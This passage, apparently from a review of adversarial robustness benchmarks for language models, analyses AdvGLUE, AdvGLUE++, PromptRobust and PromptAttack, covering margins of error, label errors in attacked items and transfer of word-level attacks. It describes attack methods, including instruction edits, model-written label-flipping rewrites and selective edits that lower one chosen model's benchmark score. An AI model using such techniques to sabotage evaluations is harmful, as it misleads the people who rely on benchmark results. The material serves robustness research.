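| GPT-4, Template 2 | 83.72% | 74.75% | 8.97 | 0.02% | 1.16% |
| GPT-4, Template 3 | 88.32% | 78.41% | 9.91 | 0.14% | 0.34% |
| GPT-3.5, Template 1 | 79.14% | 67.37% | 11.77 | 1.09% | 2.12% |
| GPT-3.5, Template 2 | 74.23% | 63.24% | 10.99 | 2.26% | 5.32% |
| GPT-3.5, Template 3 | 78.49% | 64.06% | 14.43 | 2.62% | 9.82% |

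Changing the prompt template moves the average scores in *DecodingTrust* by about four points, which roughly supports its conclusion that the template has no significant influence on robustness. The conclusion does not hold for every task. On QQP, switching from Template 1 to Template 2 lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 81.99 to 56.16 percent on attacked items and from 85.43 to 61.06 percent on unedited items. The template mattered far more than the attacks, which lowered accuracy by less than five points with either template. A robust accuracy for an instruction-tuned model is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt and the benign accuracy obtained with it.

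The two models also differed in how they failed to answer. GPT-3.5 often replied that a sentence was jumbled, unclear or ungrammatical. GPT-4 rarely did this, but it often labeled a sentence "neutral" when the prompt allowed only positive and negative. Some of these replies are sensible given the clumsy text, but the task is to choose the more fitting of two labels, and at least four of five workers agreed on one for each filtered sentence.

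How a scorer treats non-answers can change whether the warning in Template 3 seems to help. With that warning, nearly a tenth of GPT-3.5's replies to attacked text were non-answers. If they count as errors, Template 3 gives GPT-3.5 its largest performance drop. Leaving them out raises its benign accuracy to about 80.6 percent and its robust accuracy to about 71.0 percent, a drop of 9.6 points. The same calculation for Template 1 gives a drop of 11.2 points, so the warning seems to help. These figures are approximate because they apply an average non-answer rate to an average accuracy. Leaving out non-answers also raises a model's score if it declines the hardest items, so it is safer to count them as errors and report their number separately.

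Another method avoids non-answers by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each permitted label as its next word and choosing the most probable label. This requires access to those probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. It also measures something slightly different, because it records a label even when the model would otherwise have responded with an objection to the sentence.

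### How precise a score is

Even a well-chosen prompt leaves the luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. Sampling error is then the amount by which the score would vary from one such sample to another. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error and the 95 percent interval are

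SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

interval = *p* ± 1.96 × SE

At 80 percent accuracy on the 78 QQP development items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 78), or 4.5 points, so the margin of error is about 9 points either way. The following table shows the same calculation for every part of AdvGLUE.

| Task | Development items | Margin at 80% accuracy | Test items | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
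| SST-2 | 148 | ±6.4 | 1,420 | ±2.1 |
| QQP | 78 | ±8.9 | 422 | ±3.8 |
| MNLI, matched | 121 | ±7.1 | 766 | ±2.8 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 162 | ±6.2 | 1,098 | ±2.4 |
| QNLI | 148 | ±6.4 | 968 | ±2.5 |
| RTE | 81 | ±8.7 | 304 | ±4.5 |
| All items together | 738 | ±2.9 | 4,978 | ±1.1 |

Some differences between scores fall within these margins. GPT-4 with Template 1 scored 92.18 percent on attacked QQP items and 91.87 percent on unedited ones, but with 422 items, a 0.3-point difference does not show that the attacks raised its score. FreeLB's 0.26-point advantage over plain RoBERTa is also too small to count as evidence of greater robustness, although Wang and colleagues list FreeLB among the particularly helpful methods. GPT-3.5's 26-point difference between two templates on QQP is far too large to be sampling error.

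The usual formula gives intervals that are somewhat too narrow for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 items. The formula fails when a model gets everything right, because the interval then has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50 percent, or a Bayesian equivalent. For 62 correct answers out of 78, the usual interval runs from 70.5 to 88.4 percent and the Wilson interval from 69.2 to 87.0 percent. For 78 out of 78, the Wilson interval runs from 95.3 to 100 percent. They also advise treating the parts of a large benchmark separately, so the total of 738 items does not make a claim about QQP more precise.

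### Items that share a source

All these calculations assume that the items are independent, but many AdvGLUE items are not. The two versions of the Dutch Republic question share almost all their words, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get the other wrong too. Such overlap must be common, because the SST-2 test set has 1,262 attacked sentences without the CheckList items, while 90 percent of GLUE's SST-2 development set is only about 785 source sentences. That is an average of at least 1.6 attacked versions per source, and more if some sources have none.

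The cost depends on how strongly the results for items from the same source are correlated. If each source supplies *m* items and their correlation is *ρ*, the margin grows by a factor of

√( 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* )

With two items per source and a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the whole development set rises from 2.9 to 3.5 points. If a model always got both items from a source right or both wrong, the 738 items would give only as much information as 369 independent ones, and the margin would be 4.1 points.

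Tests in other fields show how large the effect can become. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from templates that each have many variants. When every problem came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. On programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from, the correlation was much weaker, at about 0.03 for a typical system. AdvGLUE has fewer versions per source than the mathematics sets, and its versions contain different attacks, so its margins should grow much less than threefold. There is no need to guess, though, because the annotated files identify the original text. Researchers can group the items by source and calculate a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how often items from the same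 group are right or wrong together:

SE<sub>clustered</sub> = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) )

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, *s̄* is the model's accuracy, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items with the same source. When Miller applied this correction to DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow on very small sets, such as the QQP development items.

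### Comparing two models

Comparisons between models can be more precise than the separate margins suggest, because every model answers the same fixed items. If two models find the same items hard, much of the sampling error affects both scores equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. With *r* as the correlation between their item-by-item results, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

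SE<sub>difference</sub> = √( SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* SE<sub>A</sub> SE<sub>B</sub> )

Suppose two models score 80 and 76 percent on the 738 development items. If the calculation ignores the pairing (*r* = 0), the 4-point difference has a margin of 4.2 points and could be chance. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to 3.0 points and the first model is probably better. Shared sources would widen both margins. The AdvGLUE leaderboard gives only one average per model, which isn't enough for this calculation, but anyone who runs both models on the published items can do it. The same method works for the performance drop, with each pair made up of one model's results on a source example and on its attacked version.

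Scores also vary between runs when a text generator chooses its words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results, or using the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted labels. He advises against reducing the randomness just to steady the score, since that can change the model's behaviour and may not make the estimate more precise.

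## Attacking instruction-tuned models: AdvGLUE++

Wang and colleagues aimed AdvGLUE's attacks at BERT and RoBERTa, classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples for each task. Such classifiers learn to rely on patterns specific to one dataset, such as a single word that usually appears in favourable reviews, and an attack searches for edits that exploit those patterns. A generative model such as GPT-4 can classify the same sentence from a prompt alone, splits words into different fragments, and was trained on text containing many misspellings. It may share some of BERT's weaknesses, but an edit tuned to BERT can easily fail against it.

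*DecodingTrust* found that GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 19.8 percent of the AdvGLUE items from word-level attacks, but to 37.2 percent of those with an added tautology and 33.3 percent of those with a random web address or user handle. The added text does not depend on the surrogate model, whereas the word-level attacks selected edits by their effect on BERT-type models. GPT-4's lower error rate on the word-level items could mean that it is robust, or that the edits were tuned to the wrong kind of model. Xu and colleagues think transferred examples like these very likely do not genuinely measure a model's robustness. *DecodingTrust* reran the attacks on models closer to GPT-4 to create AdvGLUE++.

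### From a label's score to a label word

A BERT-type classifier ends in a layer that computes one score, *z*ₖ, for each permitted label *k*. An instruction-tuned model has no such layer. It receives a prompt, *T*(*x*′), which contains the edited text and the question, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The new attacks therefore use the probability of the word that stands for each label, given the prompt. *DecodingTrust* describes this change in words only. In the notation used earlier, with *w*ₖ as the word for label *k* and *y* as the correct label, the two objectives are roughly these:

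| | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
| What the surrogate receives | The edited text, *x*′ | A prompt containing it, *T*(*x*′) |
| What the attack lowers | *p*(*y* \| *x*′) = exp(*z*<sub>*y*</sub>) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ) | *P*(*w*<sub>*y*</sub> \| *T*(*x*′)) |
| When it succeeds | Another label has a higher score | Another label word is more probable |

If the surrogate splits a label word into several pieces, the word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the prompt and the pieces before it:

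*P*(*w* | *T*(*x*′)) = Π *P*(*w*ₜ | *T*(*x*′), *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁)

The classifier's probabilities add up to 1 across the permitted labels, so lowering one raises the others. This isn't true of label words, because the model can also give probability to other words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surrogate gives "positive" a probability of 0.62 and "negative" 0.30 for an unedited review, leaving 0.08 for other words. One edit changes these to 0.35 and 0.28, because much of the probability moves to "neutral". A second edit changes them to 0.42 and 0.50 instead. The first edit lowers the probability of the correct word, "positive", further, but only the second makes "negative" the more probable label. An attack therefore needs to compare the label words with each other, and *DecodingTrust* mentions that its objective also uses the probabilities of wrong labels.

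The rest of each attack is largely unchanged. TextFooler, for instance, can still rank the words and try synonyms one by one, using the new probability to measure progress. SemAttack also needs gradients, and OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's parameters, so the researchers ran the attacks on open models and then gave the resulting texts to OpenAI's models.

### Three surrogates and 42,017 items

The surrogates were three closely related open models from early 2023. Alpaca-7B is Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on instruction data generated by GPT-3.5. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared online, and StableVicuna-13B is Vicuna trained further on human feedback. GPT-3.5 was also one of the models under test, so Alpaca's training on its output could help attacks transfer to it, though this would make them less representative of attacks on unrelated models.

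AdvGLUE++ uses five word-level attacks against each surrogate: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and SemAttack. It leaves out the rewritten sentences, distractions and human-written items that make up almost half of AdvGLUE. The number of resulting examples varies widely by task and surrogate.

| Task | Alpaca | Vicuna | StableVicuna | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2,125 | 1,697 | 1,970 | 5,792 |
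| QQP | 1,080 | 5,701 | 4,602 | 11,383 |
| MNLI, matched | 1,696 | 837 | 1,164 | 3,697 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 1,609 | 502 | 1,852 | 3,963 |
| QNLI | 4,550 | 2,703 | 7,734 | 14,987 |
| RTE | 424 | 684 | 1,087 | 2,195 |
| All tasks | 11,484 | 12,124 | 18,409 | 42,017 |

AdvGLUE++ is more than eight times the size of AdvGLUE's test set, but it contains far less than eight times as much independent evidence. The five attacks on QNLI started from 1,000 source examples, so one edited version per attack of each source would give 5,000 items per surrogate. StableVicuna has 7,734, so some attacks must have produced several versions of the same source. Margins of error for these scores therefore need the clustered formula.

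### How well the examples transferred

GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 78.18 percent on AdvGLUE to 55.64 percent on the items made against Alpaca, 58.99 percent on those made against Vicuna and 63.34 percent on those made against StableVicuna. GPT-3.5's average fell from 67.37 percent to 49.23, 50.42 and 59.73 percent, respectively, on the same three sets. The averages weight the six tasks in this table equally.

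| Task | Model | AdvGLUE | Made against Alpaca | Made against Vicuna | Made against StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | GPT-4 | 69.92% | 77.17% | 84.56% | 78.58% |
| SST-2 | GPT-3.5 | 62.60% | 64.94% | 72.89% | 70.61% |
| QQP | GPT-4 | 92.18% | 23.14% | 68.76% | 51.02% |
| QQP | GPT-3.5 | 81.99% | 24.62% | 70.57% | 56.35% |
| MNLI, matched | GPT-4 | 69.97% | 65.74% | 47.43% | 71.39% |
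| MNLI, matched | GPT-3.5 | 57.70% | 53.41% | 22.94% | 62.63% |
| MNLI, mismatched | GPT-4 | 68.03% | 61.71% | 31.47% | 61.88% |
| MNLI, mismatched | GPT-3.5 | 53.00% | 51.95% | 19.72% | 52.86% |
| QNLI | GPT-4 | 80.16% | 57.51% | 76.40% | 65.43% |
| QNLI | GPT-3.5 | 67.04% | 54.21% | 71.11% | 59.62% |
| RTE | GPT-4 | 88.81% | 48.58% | 45.32% | 51.79% |
| RTE | GPT-3.5 | 81.90% | 46.22% | 45.32% | 56.30% |

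*DecodingTrust* concludes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both remain vulnerable to strong attacks, but the results vary by task. On sentiment, both models did better on every part of AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE. They lost points mostly on tasks that compare two texts. On the Alpaca part, one of these tasks, QQP, accounts for 11.5 of the 22.5 points GPT-4 lost and more than half of GPT-3.5's loss.

AdvGLUE also contains other kinds of attack, which makes it an imperfect baseline. The contrast is larger when only word-level attacks are compared. GPT-4's error rate on them, averaged over the five attacks, rises from 19.8 percent on AdvGLUE to 43.0 percent on the Alpaca items, and GPT-3.5's rises from 27.5 to 47.3 percent. But AdvGLUE's items had passed human checks, so the change of surrogate is only one possible reason for the rise.

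The performance drops are less reliable than the accuracies. *DecodingTrust* lists drops of 24 to 32 points for GPT-4, which all imply the same benign accuracy of 87.6 percent, GPT-4's accuracy on the source examples for AdvGLUE's test set. But each part of AdvGLUE++ comes from a different mix of source examples, because an attack succeeds only if the surrogate model first answered correctly and an edit changed its answer. Measuring the drop properly would require comparing each attacked example with its own source.

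The most effective attack depended on the surrogate. These are the error rates that each attack caused, averaged over GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the same six tasks:

| Attack | Made against Alpaca | Made against Vicuna | Made against StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 30.3% | 39.9% | 37.9% |
| TextFooler | 42.4% | **60.9%** | 33.0% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 52.5% | 56.8% | 40.5% |
| SememePSO | 44.3% | 57.7% | 32.5% |
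| SemAttack | **56.1%** | 40.6% | **44.3%** |

SemAttack transferred best from Alpaca and StableVicuna, and TextFooler transferred best from Vicuna. Against GPT-4 alone, BERT-ATTACK slightly outperformed SemAttack on the Alpaca items, 52.3 percent to 50.9 percent.

Some of the results behind these averages come from very few examples. Among its main findings, *DecodingTrust* reports that BERT-ATTACK examples made against Vicuna fooled GPT-3.5 every time on mismatched MNLI. It doesn't list the number of items per attack, but its percentages for the two GPT models fit 457 items from SemAttack, 17 from TextFooler, 13 from TextBugger, 11 from SememePSO and 4 from BERT-ATTACK. These counts add up to the 502 items in the size table and reproduce both models' overall accuracy exactly. The 100 percent success rate therefore means that GPT-3.5 got all four BERT-ATTACK items wrong, while GPT-4 got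 two of them right.

The same calculation for the other tasks puts SemAttack's share of the Vicuna items at about 69 percent. TextFooler still has the highest error rate for GPT-4 when the Vicuna items from all tasks are pooled, so the averaging doesn't explain its lead. But each task's robust accuracy pools the items from all five attacks, so on the Vicuna items it mostly measures resistance to SemAttack.

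### The missing label check

*DecodingTrust* notes that human validation makes AdvGLUE's annotations reliable, but it describes neither human validation nor a fidelity filter for AdvGLUE++. Its data sheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, refers readers to the paper and website for details of cleaning and labelling, and says that any errors found will be corrected. As far as the paper shows, the only protection against an attack making the original label wrong is whatever constraints each attack program applies to its output.

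This could matter a lot, judging by the votes on AdvGLUE. Workers rejected between 53 and 71 percent of the word-level examples they saw, depending on the task, even though those examples had passed two automatic filters. They might reject a smaller share of AdvGLUE++, because no transfer filter selected examples that several models got "wrong", or a larger share, because nothing removed the heavily edited sentences.

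Xu and colleagues come closest to inspecting AdvGLUE++, which they describe as made "without any filtering". When they apply AdvGLUE's limit of 15 percent changed words, GPT-3.5's average attack success rate falls from 39.23 to 6.64 percent. Their filter replaces each rejected example with its unedited source, so the fall comes from successful attacks that exceeded the limit. These made up about 83 percent of all successful attacks and about 92 percent of those on RTE.

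They take the 6.64 percent success rate as evidence that AdvGLUE++ is a weak test, since AdvGLUE's rate on the same model was 25.51 percent. But the two rates aren't comparable, because AdvGLUE's includes only examples that survived its filters, while AdvGLUE++'s counts every rejected example as a failed attack. The low rate could mean that lightly edited examples seldom fool GPT-3.5, or that AdvGLUE++ contains few of them.

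In any case, a count of changed words can't show whether the labels are right. Xu and colleagues also print several AdvGLUE++ items with a BERTScore below 0.85 and judge that their meaning has changed significantly. They chose those items for their low similarity and were presenting a rival attack, so the examples show that AdvGLUE++ contains damaged sentences but not how many.

### Question pairs on which both models score below chance

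The clearest warning sign is in the QQP items made against Alpaca. GPT-4 answered 23.14 percent of them correctly and GPT-3.5 24.62 percent, about half the accuracy expected from guessing. With 1,080 items, chance can't explain a gap of more than 25 points. Non-answers can't explain it either, since they made up only 0.8 percent of GPT-4's replies to the Alpaca items and 3.6 percent of GPT-3.5's.

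If the edits only made a model's answers more random, its accuracy would move towards 50 percent. To score well below that, the model has to disagree with the answer key consistently. One explanation is that the edits exploit a weakness shared by Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other is that many edits changed the correct label, so the answer key marks the models' correct answers as wrong.

Word substitutions are especially likely to change the correct label in QQP. Replacing an important word in one of two equivalent questions can easily make their meanings differ, but a random replacement will rarely make two different questions equivalent. Widespread label changes are therefore plausible if most of the Alpaca items started as equivalent pairs, while GPT-4's errors are probably real if most started as non-equivalent pairs. A different mix of original labels might also explain why GPT-4 scored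 68.76 percent on the QQP items made against Vicuna. Anyone with the dataset can count the original labels without new annotation.

A simple calculation shows how many labels would have to be wrong if that were the whole explanation. Let *q* be the share of items whose correct label has changed, and let *a* be the model's accuracy when judged by what the edited questions now mean. If the model is equally accurate on changed and unchanged items, its reported score is

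score = *a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

and therefore

*q* = (*a* − score) / (2*a* − 1)

GPT-4 correctly classified 91.87 percent of unedited QQP pairs. If it classified the edited pairs equally well, *q* would be (0.919 − 0.231) / 0.837, or about 82 percent. For GPT-3.5, which correctly classified 85.43 percent of unedited pairs, *q* would be about 86 percent.

Those rates are very high, even for unfiltered attacks. When at least four workers agreed on a label for one of AdvGLUE's word-level QQP examples, their label differed from the original about 48 percent of the time. If the same share of the Alpaca items had changed labels, and GPT-4 judged the changed items as accurately as unedited ones, it would still have to misjudge almost two thirds of the pairs whose labels were still valid to score 23 percent. Either label changes are much more common in AdvGLUE++ than in AdvGLUE, or GPT-4 also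 has a real weakness on these pairs.

The error rates for each attack also suggest both changed labels and a real weakness in the model. GPT-4 was wrong on 51 percent of the questions with TextBugger's typos, between 70 and 77 percent of those with word swaps from TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and SememePSO, and 89 percent of those with SemAttack's edits. Word swaps change meaning more often than typos do, so changed labels would produce this order. But typos seldom change a label, so a 51 percent error rate on them is hard to explain without some real weakness, unless the unfiltered attack made some of the questions unreadable.

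Comparing the two GPT models supports the explanation that the edits changed the correct labels. GPT-4 is more accurate than GPT-3.5 by six points on unedited QQP pairs and by ten on AdvGLUE's QQP items, but it scores lower on all three QQP parts of AdvGLUE++. When most labels are wrong, the more accurate model gets the lower score. *DecodingTrust* also summarises adversarial robustness for eight models, from Falcon-7B to GPT-4. Their scores range from 31.8 to 80.4 percent on SST-2, but only from 41.6 to 52.2 percent on QQP, where GPT-4 scores below Vicuna-7B. A reading test that can't separate a small open model from GPT-4 is probably flawed. However, a weakness common to all language models could produce the same result, and some shared tendencies are likely because Alpaca was trained on GPT-3.5's output.

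RTE is doubtful too. Like QQP, it has two labels, and GPT-4 scored between 45 and 52 percent on all three parts, compared with 94.4 percent on unedited pairs. On mismatched MNLI items made against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 scored 19.72 percent, well below the one third expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 31.47 percent on the same items, so at least some of GPT-3.5's errors there probably come from the model rather than the items.

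### Relabelling the items

People would have to relabel a sample to decide between the explanations. Five workers could vote on each item, as in AdvGLUE, without seeing the original label or the unedited text. The sample should include at most one version of each source, plus some unedited pairs to measure the workers' ordinary error rate. Comparing the workers' labels with GPT-4's answers would then sort the items as follows.

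| Workers choose | GPT-4 answers | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| The original label | The original label | GPT-4 resisted a valid attack |
| The original label | The other label | The attack exposed a real error |
| The other label | The other label | The edit changed the label, and GPT-4 was right |
| The other label | The original label | GPT-4 was wrong but received credit |
| No label with four votes | Either | The item is too unclear to score |

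Workers should confirm the original label on only about 18 percent of the Alpaca question pairs if changed labels explain everything, and on nearly all of them if shared weakness does. A random sample of 100 pairs, requiring 500 votes, would distinguish these two extremes with a margin of error of at most 10 points. Estimating the exact mixture, or checking every combination of task, surrogate and attack, would require a few thousand items.

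Nobody appears to have published such an audit of AdvGLUE++. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) reports a similar exercise for models that grade generated text. Three annotators judged 780 attacked responses as good or bad by majority vote. Of the originally good responses that TextFooler had edited, they rated 65 percent as bad. The paper presents a competing attack and studies a different task, but it shows that a check of this size is feasible.

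Later work still relies on the original labels. The evaluation platform aiXamine scores each model on QQP by the share of AdvGLUE++ labels it reproduces. The open model Mixtral scored 57 percent on those question pairs in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), again not far above chance. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) trains models for robustness on 40 percent of the dataset. Wrong labels do more damage in training than in a test, because they train a model to keep the same answer when a change in meaning should alter it.

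## Attacks on the instruction, attacks written by a model, and attacks on one chosen model

The attacks described so far edit the test item, which can make its label wrong. An instruction-tuned model also takes an instruction, such as a request to sort reviews into positive and negative, and a tester can edit that instead. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark first called PromptBench, attacks the instruction and leaves the items unchanged. Because the whole dataset shares one instruction, a single damaging edit can cause errors on many items.

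### Editing the instruction

Let *P* be the instruction, *δ* an edit to it, and *D* a dataset of items *x* with labels *y*. The attack looks for the permitted edit that does the most damage across the dataset:

maximise Σ *L*( *f*([*P* + *δ*, *x*]), *y* ) over all *δ* in *C*

The model *f* receives the edited instruction followed by the item. *L* is a loss that grows as the answers get worse, the sum runs over every item in *D*, and *C* is the set of permitted edits.

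For each dataset, the team wrote ten instructions that describe the task and ten that give the model a role, such as a sentiment classifier. They made a second version of each with three worked examples, which gave four types of instruction. They kept the three most accurate of each type and attacked those twelve in seven ways. TextBugger and DeepWordBug add typos, and TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK swap words. Two distraction attacks append a random string or a tautology. The last attack replaces the instruction with one written in another language and machine-translated into English.

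Twelve instructions and seven attacks give 84 attacked prompts for each pair of model and dataset. Zhu and colleagues attacked five models on 13 datasets, including most of GLUE, but left out four datasets for Vicuna and Llama 2, whose output on them was meaningless. The remaining 57 pairs give 57 × 84 = 4,788 attacked prompts, the number they report. The sum in their footnote has an extra factor of three, so it comes to 3,444 instead.

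They measure damage by the performance drop rate, which is relative to the model's score with the unedited instruction:

PDR = 1 − Σ *M*( *f*([*A*(*P*), *x*]), *y* ) / Σ *M*( *f*([*P*, *x*]), *y* )

For classification, *M* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a fall in accuracy from 80 to 60 percent gives a rate of 0.25. A negative rate means the attack raised the score.

| Model | Average drop rate | SST-2 drop rate | SST-2 accuracy, unedited instructions |
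|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.69 | 0.83 | 21.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.51 | 0.24 | 90.3% |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.17 | 92.9% |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.13 | 0.04 | 94.8% |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.24 | – |

Vicuna's drop rate of 0.69 is high partly because Vicuna had little accuracy to lose. Before any attack, it scored 21.1 percent on SST-2, where guessing would score about 50, so many of its replies can't have been usable labels. Taking the SST-2 figures at face value, Vicuna lost about 18 percentage points and ChatGPT about 16. Vicuna's real loss was probably larger, since the team attacked its best instructions, but the drop rate still exaggerates the difference between the two models.

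GPT-4's drop of 0.08 is hard to compare with the others for a different reason. Each attack needs about 100 passes through a dataset, which was too expensive with GPT-4, so Zhu and colleagues tested it only on prompts made against ChatGPT. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may look robust only because the attacks transferred poorly. It is fairer to compare it with other models tested on prompts made against ChatGPT. Averaged over the seven attacks, those prompts lowered the results of Flan-T5-large and Flan-UL2 by only 0.02 to 0.03, even though the team had picked the most damaging prompts for that test. By this comparison, GPT-4 was the most affected of the three.

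*PromptRobust* gives an average drop of 39 percent for word-level attacks in its introduction, but its results table lists 31 percent for TextFooler and 33 percent for BERT-ATTACK. Vicuna and Llama 2 raise these averages. The mean drop for the other four models is about 21 percent for TextFooler and 25 percent for BERT-ATTACK.

### Whether the instruction still asks the same question

If an attack edits the instruction, the item's label stays correct only if the new wording still asks for the same thing. In one example, the instruction was to calculate the "answer" to a mathematics problem, and TextFooler changed "answer" to "address". BERT-ATTACK changed the same word to "sum", so a model that adds the numbers is following its instructions.

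Five people compared 100 attacked prompts with their originals. The sample left out the distractions, which don't alter the original words. Zhu and colleagues report that at least 85 percent were acceptable, though a chart caption describes this figure as an average over all raters and attacks. The raters rejected an instruction to "pause between" positive and negative, where the original said "choose between". They accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", so their standard wasn't strict. Unacceptable prompts account for little of the average damage, since excluding them lowered TextFooler's drop rate only from 0.31 to 0.29 and BERT-ATTACK's from 0.33 to 0.31.

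A larger doubt is whether the models chose the wrong label or failed to give one. Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 attacked instructions together with AdvGLUE's development items. With TextFooler's instructions, its average fell from 66.9 percent to 10.7 percent, and it scored zero on RTE. Guessing would have done much better, so GPT-4 must have either reversed every answer or, more plausibly, replied with something other than the two labels. Zhu and colleagues mention one such reply, "None of the above choices". Their scoring counts it as an error, although it is a different failure from mistaking praise for criticism.

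Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to instructions comes from scoring of this kind. They gave seven models twelve rewordings of each instruction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation across instructions was 28 percentage points with this scoring, and about half a point when a judge model read the written replies instead. Some sensitivity remained. When people checked the answers to 300 questions, they found that 27 percent of the questions were answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. Hua and colleagues used ordinary paraphrases and didn't search for damaging ones, so their results don't refute *PromptRobust*, but they make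 it risky to use its drop rates to estimate how much a user's typo or clumsy phrasing would reduce performance.

### Asking a model for the rewrite

Xu and colleagues replaced the attack program with a request to the model under test. Their method, PromptAttack, sends a request with three parts:

- **The original input:** the source example and its correct label.
- **The objective:** a new sentence that keeps the meaning but receives a different label.
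- **The guidance:** one permitted kind of edit, with an instruction to return only the new sentence.

The guidance comes in nine versions. Three change characters, three change words, and three work on the whole sentence by adding a random user handle, paraphrasing, or changing the syntax. PromptAttack tries all nine and applies the fidelity filter described earlier. Character and word edits may change at most 15 percent of the words, and every edit must reach AdvGLUE's average BERTScore for the task, about 0.93. Of the edited sentences that fool the model, PromptAttack keeps the one with the highest BERTScore. A variant adds five sample edits to each request.

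The table gives average attack success rates over the five tasks, counting the two parts of MNLI separately. The filter applies to AdvGLUE++ and PromptAttack but not to AdvGLUE, which was already filtered when it was built.

| Model under test | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | PromptAttack | PromptAttack with sample edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.6% | 9.8% | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.8% | 10.4% | 63.2% | 61.8% |
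| GPT-3.5 | 25.5% | 6.6% | 42.5% | 48.3% |

The sample edits helped against GPT-3.5 but not against Llama 2. The 7B Llama 2 model tended to copy the samples' format, returning the old sentence, an arrow and the new sentence, and the filter rejected many of these outputs.

PromptAttack's lead over AdvGLUE depends on having nine tries. Against GPT-3.5, its most successful single kind of edit had an average success rate of 17.0 percent, below AdvGLUE's 25.5 percent. PromptAttack reaches 48.3 percent only by taking the best of the nine. Jia and Liang's AddSent also gained from extra tries.

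PromptAttack's lead over AdvGLUE++ depends heavily on the filter. Without it, PromptAttack with sample edits succeeds against GPT-3.5 59.2 percent of the time and AdvGLUE++ 39.2 percent, which shrinks the gap from 42 points to 20. On RTE, unfiltered AdvGLUE++ is ahead, 51.8 percent to 43.4. Xu and colleagues call the unfiltered rates meaningless, but passing the filter doesn't show that PromptAttack's sentences keep their labels.

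The two conditions in the objective usually conflict. A sentence that keeps its meaning should normally keep its label, so the easiest way to get a different label is to change the meaning. One negative review called a film with "virtually no interesting elements" an endurance challenge. The rewrite called it "an exhilarating triple-espresso endurance challenge", and GPT-3.5 answered "positive". Xu and colleagues count this as a successful attack, although the added adjective is praise. Other successes seem valid, such as changing "dizzy" to "dizzzy".

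When Xu and colleagues added sample edits to the request to change the syntax, the attack's success rate on sentiment rose from 17.6 to 48.9 percent. On the other tasks it stayed between about 9 and 13 percent. A free rewrite can reverse the sentiment of a review with one word, as with the added "exhilarating", so changed labels may account for much of that rise. Xu and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

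### Lowering one model's score

An attacker with an interest in a leaderboard would want one model to fail and its rivals to keep their scores. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, searched for edits that do this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. For a question *Q* with correct answer *y*, a target model *M*ₜ and reference models *M*ᵢ, the edited question *Q*′ must satisfy

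*M*ₜ(*Q*) = *y*, *M*ₜ(*Q*′) ≠ *y*, and *M*ᵢ(*Q*) = *M*ᵢ(*Q*′) = *y* for every *i*

The team used the 285 questions in MMLU's development set and three open models of similar size, each of which took a turn as the target. The attacks could edit the instruction and the question but not the answer options. After trying many of TextAttack's programs, they chose BAE, which takes substitute words from BERT, and DeepWordBug. They ran each program first unmodified and then with the added constraint that the other two models, which served as references, answer the edited question correctly. They called an attack selective if it changed the target's accuracy by over 10 points more than the others'. They also tested families of models, with the largest member as the target.

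| Attack and target | Added constraint | Target's accuracy | Other models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE on Qwen2-7B | No | 74% → 52% | Llama-3.1-8B 69% → 60%, Mistral-7B 59% → 51% |
| BAE on Mistral-7B | No | 59% → 47% | Qwen2-7B 74% → 68%, Llama-3.1-8B 69% → 64% |
| BAE on Mistral-7B | Yes | 59% → 46% | Qwen2-7B 74% → 74%, Llama-3.1-8B 69% → 71% |
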